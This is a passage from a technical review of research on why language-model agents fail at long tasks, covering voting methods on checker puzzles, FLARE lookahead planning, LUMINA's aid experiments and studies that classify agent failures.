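Making each call separate can even create a hard step. In the puzzle with 15 checkers a side, GPT-5.2 got its hardest step right half the time when it started there, and every time when it started two or three steps earlier and wrote the moves in between. LEAD therefore has the model write eight moves from the current position and eight from the one before when the single-step votes disagree. The program discards any continuation that contradicts moves it has already accepted, then takes a vote on the disputed step. With 13 checkers a side, this raised o4-mini's success rate from 0% to 76%, but used nearly five times as many tokens as ordinary voting.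 With 14 a side, Qwen3-235B did worse with LEAD, solving 84% compared with 100% with ordinary voting.

### Do longer tasks just meet more hard steps?

These results suggest a rival explanation of depth failures. A model may fail at longer tasks only because they are more likely to include a step it can't do, not because something goes wrong as the chain gets longer.

Suppose a model always fails on 1% of steps, the hard ones, which are scattered at random across tasks, and never fails on the others. It would solve about 61% of fifty-step tasks, because that is the share with no hard step. A model with a 1% chance of error on every step would also score about 61%, and both scores would fall at the same rate as tasks got longer. Repeated runs would distinguish the two, because the first model would get the same result on a given task every time. METR's agents usually do, so they look more like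 the first model.

A hard step should also stay hard when the model starts just before it. The separate calls in Checker Jumping test this because they show the model only the board, not how many moves came before. The errors still occurred at particular boards, so they can't have come from the model getting worse over a long chain.

Hard steps don't fully explain the failures, however. Writing the whole solution in one reply generally worked worse than using separate calls. If hard steps were the only cause, the two should have worked about equally well, so the difference must come from doing the steps together. GPT-5.2's hardest step also became easy when the model wrote the moves leading up to it, so the board alone doesn't determine how hard a step is. Earlier output also mattered in the running sum, where Sinha and colleagues changed accuracy at turn 100 by changing the model's earlier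 replies.

### Bad choices at the start

In both puzzles, the designers gave the model a strategy. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied tasks where the model has to find its own. The agents answered questions by following links in a database of facts, such as from a film to its director and then to the director's birthplace. The simplest agent scored the available links and took the highest-scoring one. The researchers identified traps, which are links that score well at first but lead away from the answer.

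They compared this agent with three others. Beam search keeps several partial routes and ranks them by their scores so far. Lookahead also tries out a few steps beyond each link before choosing. FLARE, their own method, explores a tree of possible routes, typically three steps deep, and has a model compare where they lead. FLARE uses the comparison to choose one link, follows it, then plans again.

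| Measure | Best immediate score | Beam search | Lookahead | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took a trap at the first step | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% | 17.8% |
| Average position of first error | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Recovered after first error | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% | 29.7% |

The best evidence about the cause comes from an experiment that controlled each agent's first link. The methods performed equally well when the researchers forced every agent to take a correct first link, and they all failed when that link was a trap. The differences between methods therefore came mainly from the first choice, with little sign of errors building up along the way. Longer routes matter here because they delay the consequences of a bad choice. This is closer to a search problem than to losing track of a running total.

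FLARE raised average accuracy on one set of questions from 59.8% to 71.8%. But a separate program did much of the planning by keeping the tree of routes and using the results of later steps to revise the first choice. The improvement shows that the agents lacked planning, but not that the models could have planned unaided.

The researchers go further and conclude that step-by-step reasoning can't amount to planning. They prove that an agent that always takes the best immediate score can do arbitrarily badly, and that a wider beam doesn't fix this. But the proof follows from how they define reasoning, and a chain of thought can also compare the consequences of two choices. Their main experiments also used Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o models, which don't reason at length by default. In their comparison on ALFWorld's simulated household tasks, an agent trained by reinforcement learning to think before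 acting succeeded 77.4% of the time, almost the same as FLARE's 77.8%. Training may therefore provide much of the benefit of outside search.

### Do different failures need different remedies?

Neuropsychologists look for double dissociations. If one patient can speak but not understand speech, and another can understand but not speak, the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms. The equivalent here would be one remedy that fixes only reasoning-depth failures and another that fixes only failures caused by general capability limits.

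Pushkin and Abbé found that having o4-mini write eight moves at a time improved its accuracy on the hardest steps of Checker Jumping but slightly lowered it on the easy ones. FLARE mostly removed failures caused by bad early choices. The remaining failures came from looping, stopping too soon or not exploring enough.

In *LUMINA*, Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues (2026) designed the most direct test. They built three games in which a program can work out the best move at any point: removing items from a list, searching a tree and crossing a grid with holes in it. At each turn, they could give the agent a hint about the next subtask, an exact description of the current state, or both. They could also delete the history once the agent had the description. The agents were mainly Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and thinking turned off.

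Planning hints helped consistently, while the value of the other aids depended on the game and the model. If long tasks failed for a single reason, the same aid should have been the most useful everywhere, so this is evidence for several causes. The aids don't separate these causes perfectly. The program needs the true state to work out the right subtask, so a planning hint can also correct an agent that has lost its place. The effect of a shorter history is harder to isolate, because the researchers deleted the history only when they also supplied the state.

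Most other studies of long agent tasks identify why agents fail without testing a fix. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 variants and Claude 4 models on web, operating-system, database and robot tasks. They used a language model to sort the failures into seven categories, after checking its judgments against a person's on 40 runs. Planning and memory failures became more prominent as tasks got longer. The researchers infer that larger models alone won't solve the problem, but they didn't test the better planning and memory they recommend. Some of their longer tasks are also several independent tasks joined together, which adds work but not necessarily depth.

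Their categories suggest different remedies. An agent that ignores an instruction still in its context might need a reminder, while one whose context has overflowed needs somewhere to store the instruction. But one run can have several faults. In *OdysseyArena* (2026), researchers read 47 failed runs by Gemini 3 Pro Preview and found poor exploration in 38, memory problems in 27 and repeated invalid actions in 13. At least 18 runs must have had both poor exploration and memory problems, so fixing only one might not have been enough for them to succeed.

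Removing one aid at a time doesn't fully solve this problem. *Aligning Progress and Feasibility* (2026) describes an agent with one memory for progress through a task and another for which actions are possible. On ALFWorld, it succeeded 90.3% of the time without the progress memory and 85.8% without the memory for possible actions. Both memories helped, but overall success rates don't show whether they prevented different failures.

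In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang and colleagues also had Claude read the 95 failed runs and judge which remedies could have worked. Claude judged that returning the agent to its state just before the original mistake would have been enough in 35 runs, and that in 56 the fault lay in a plan or policy the agent would have followed again. Nobody replayed the runs with the remedies in place to check these judgements.

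The same study found a fault outside the agents' reasoning. In 26 of 58 failed runs by one hand-built system, the model provider's content filter shut down the agent in charge, and the harness then submitted a final answer that no agent had written. Fixing the harness might have saved those runs, but better planning or memory probably would not have.
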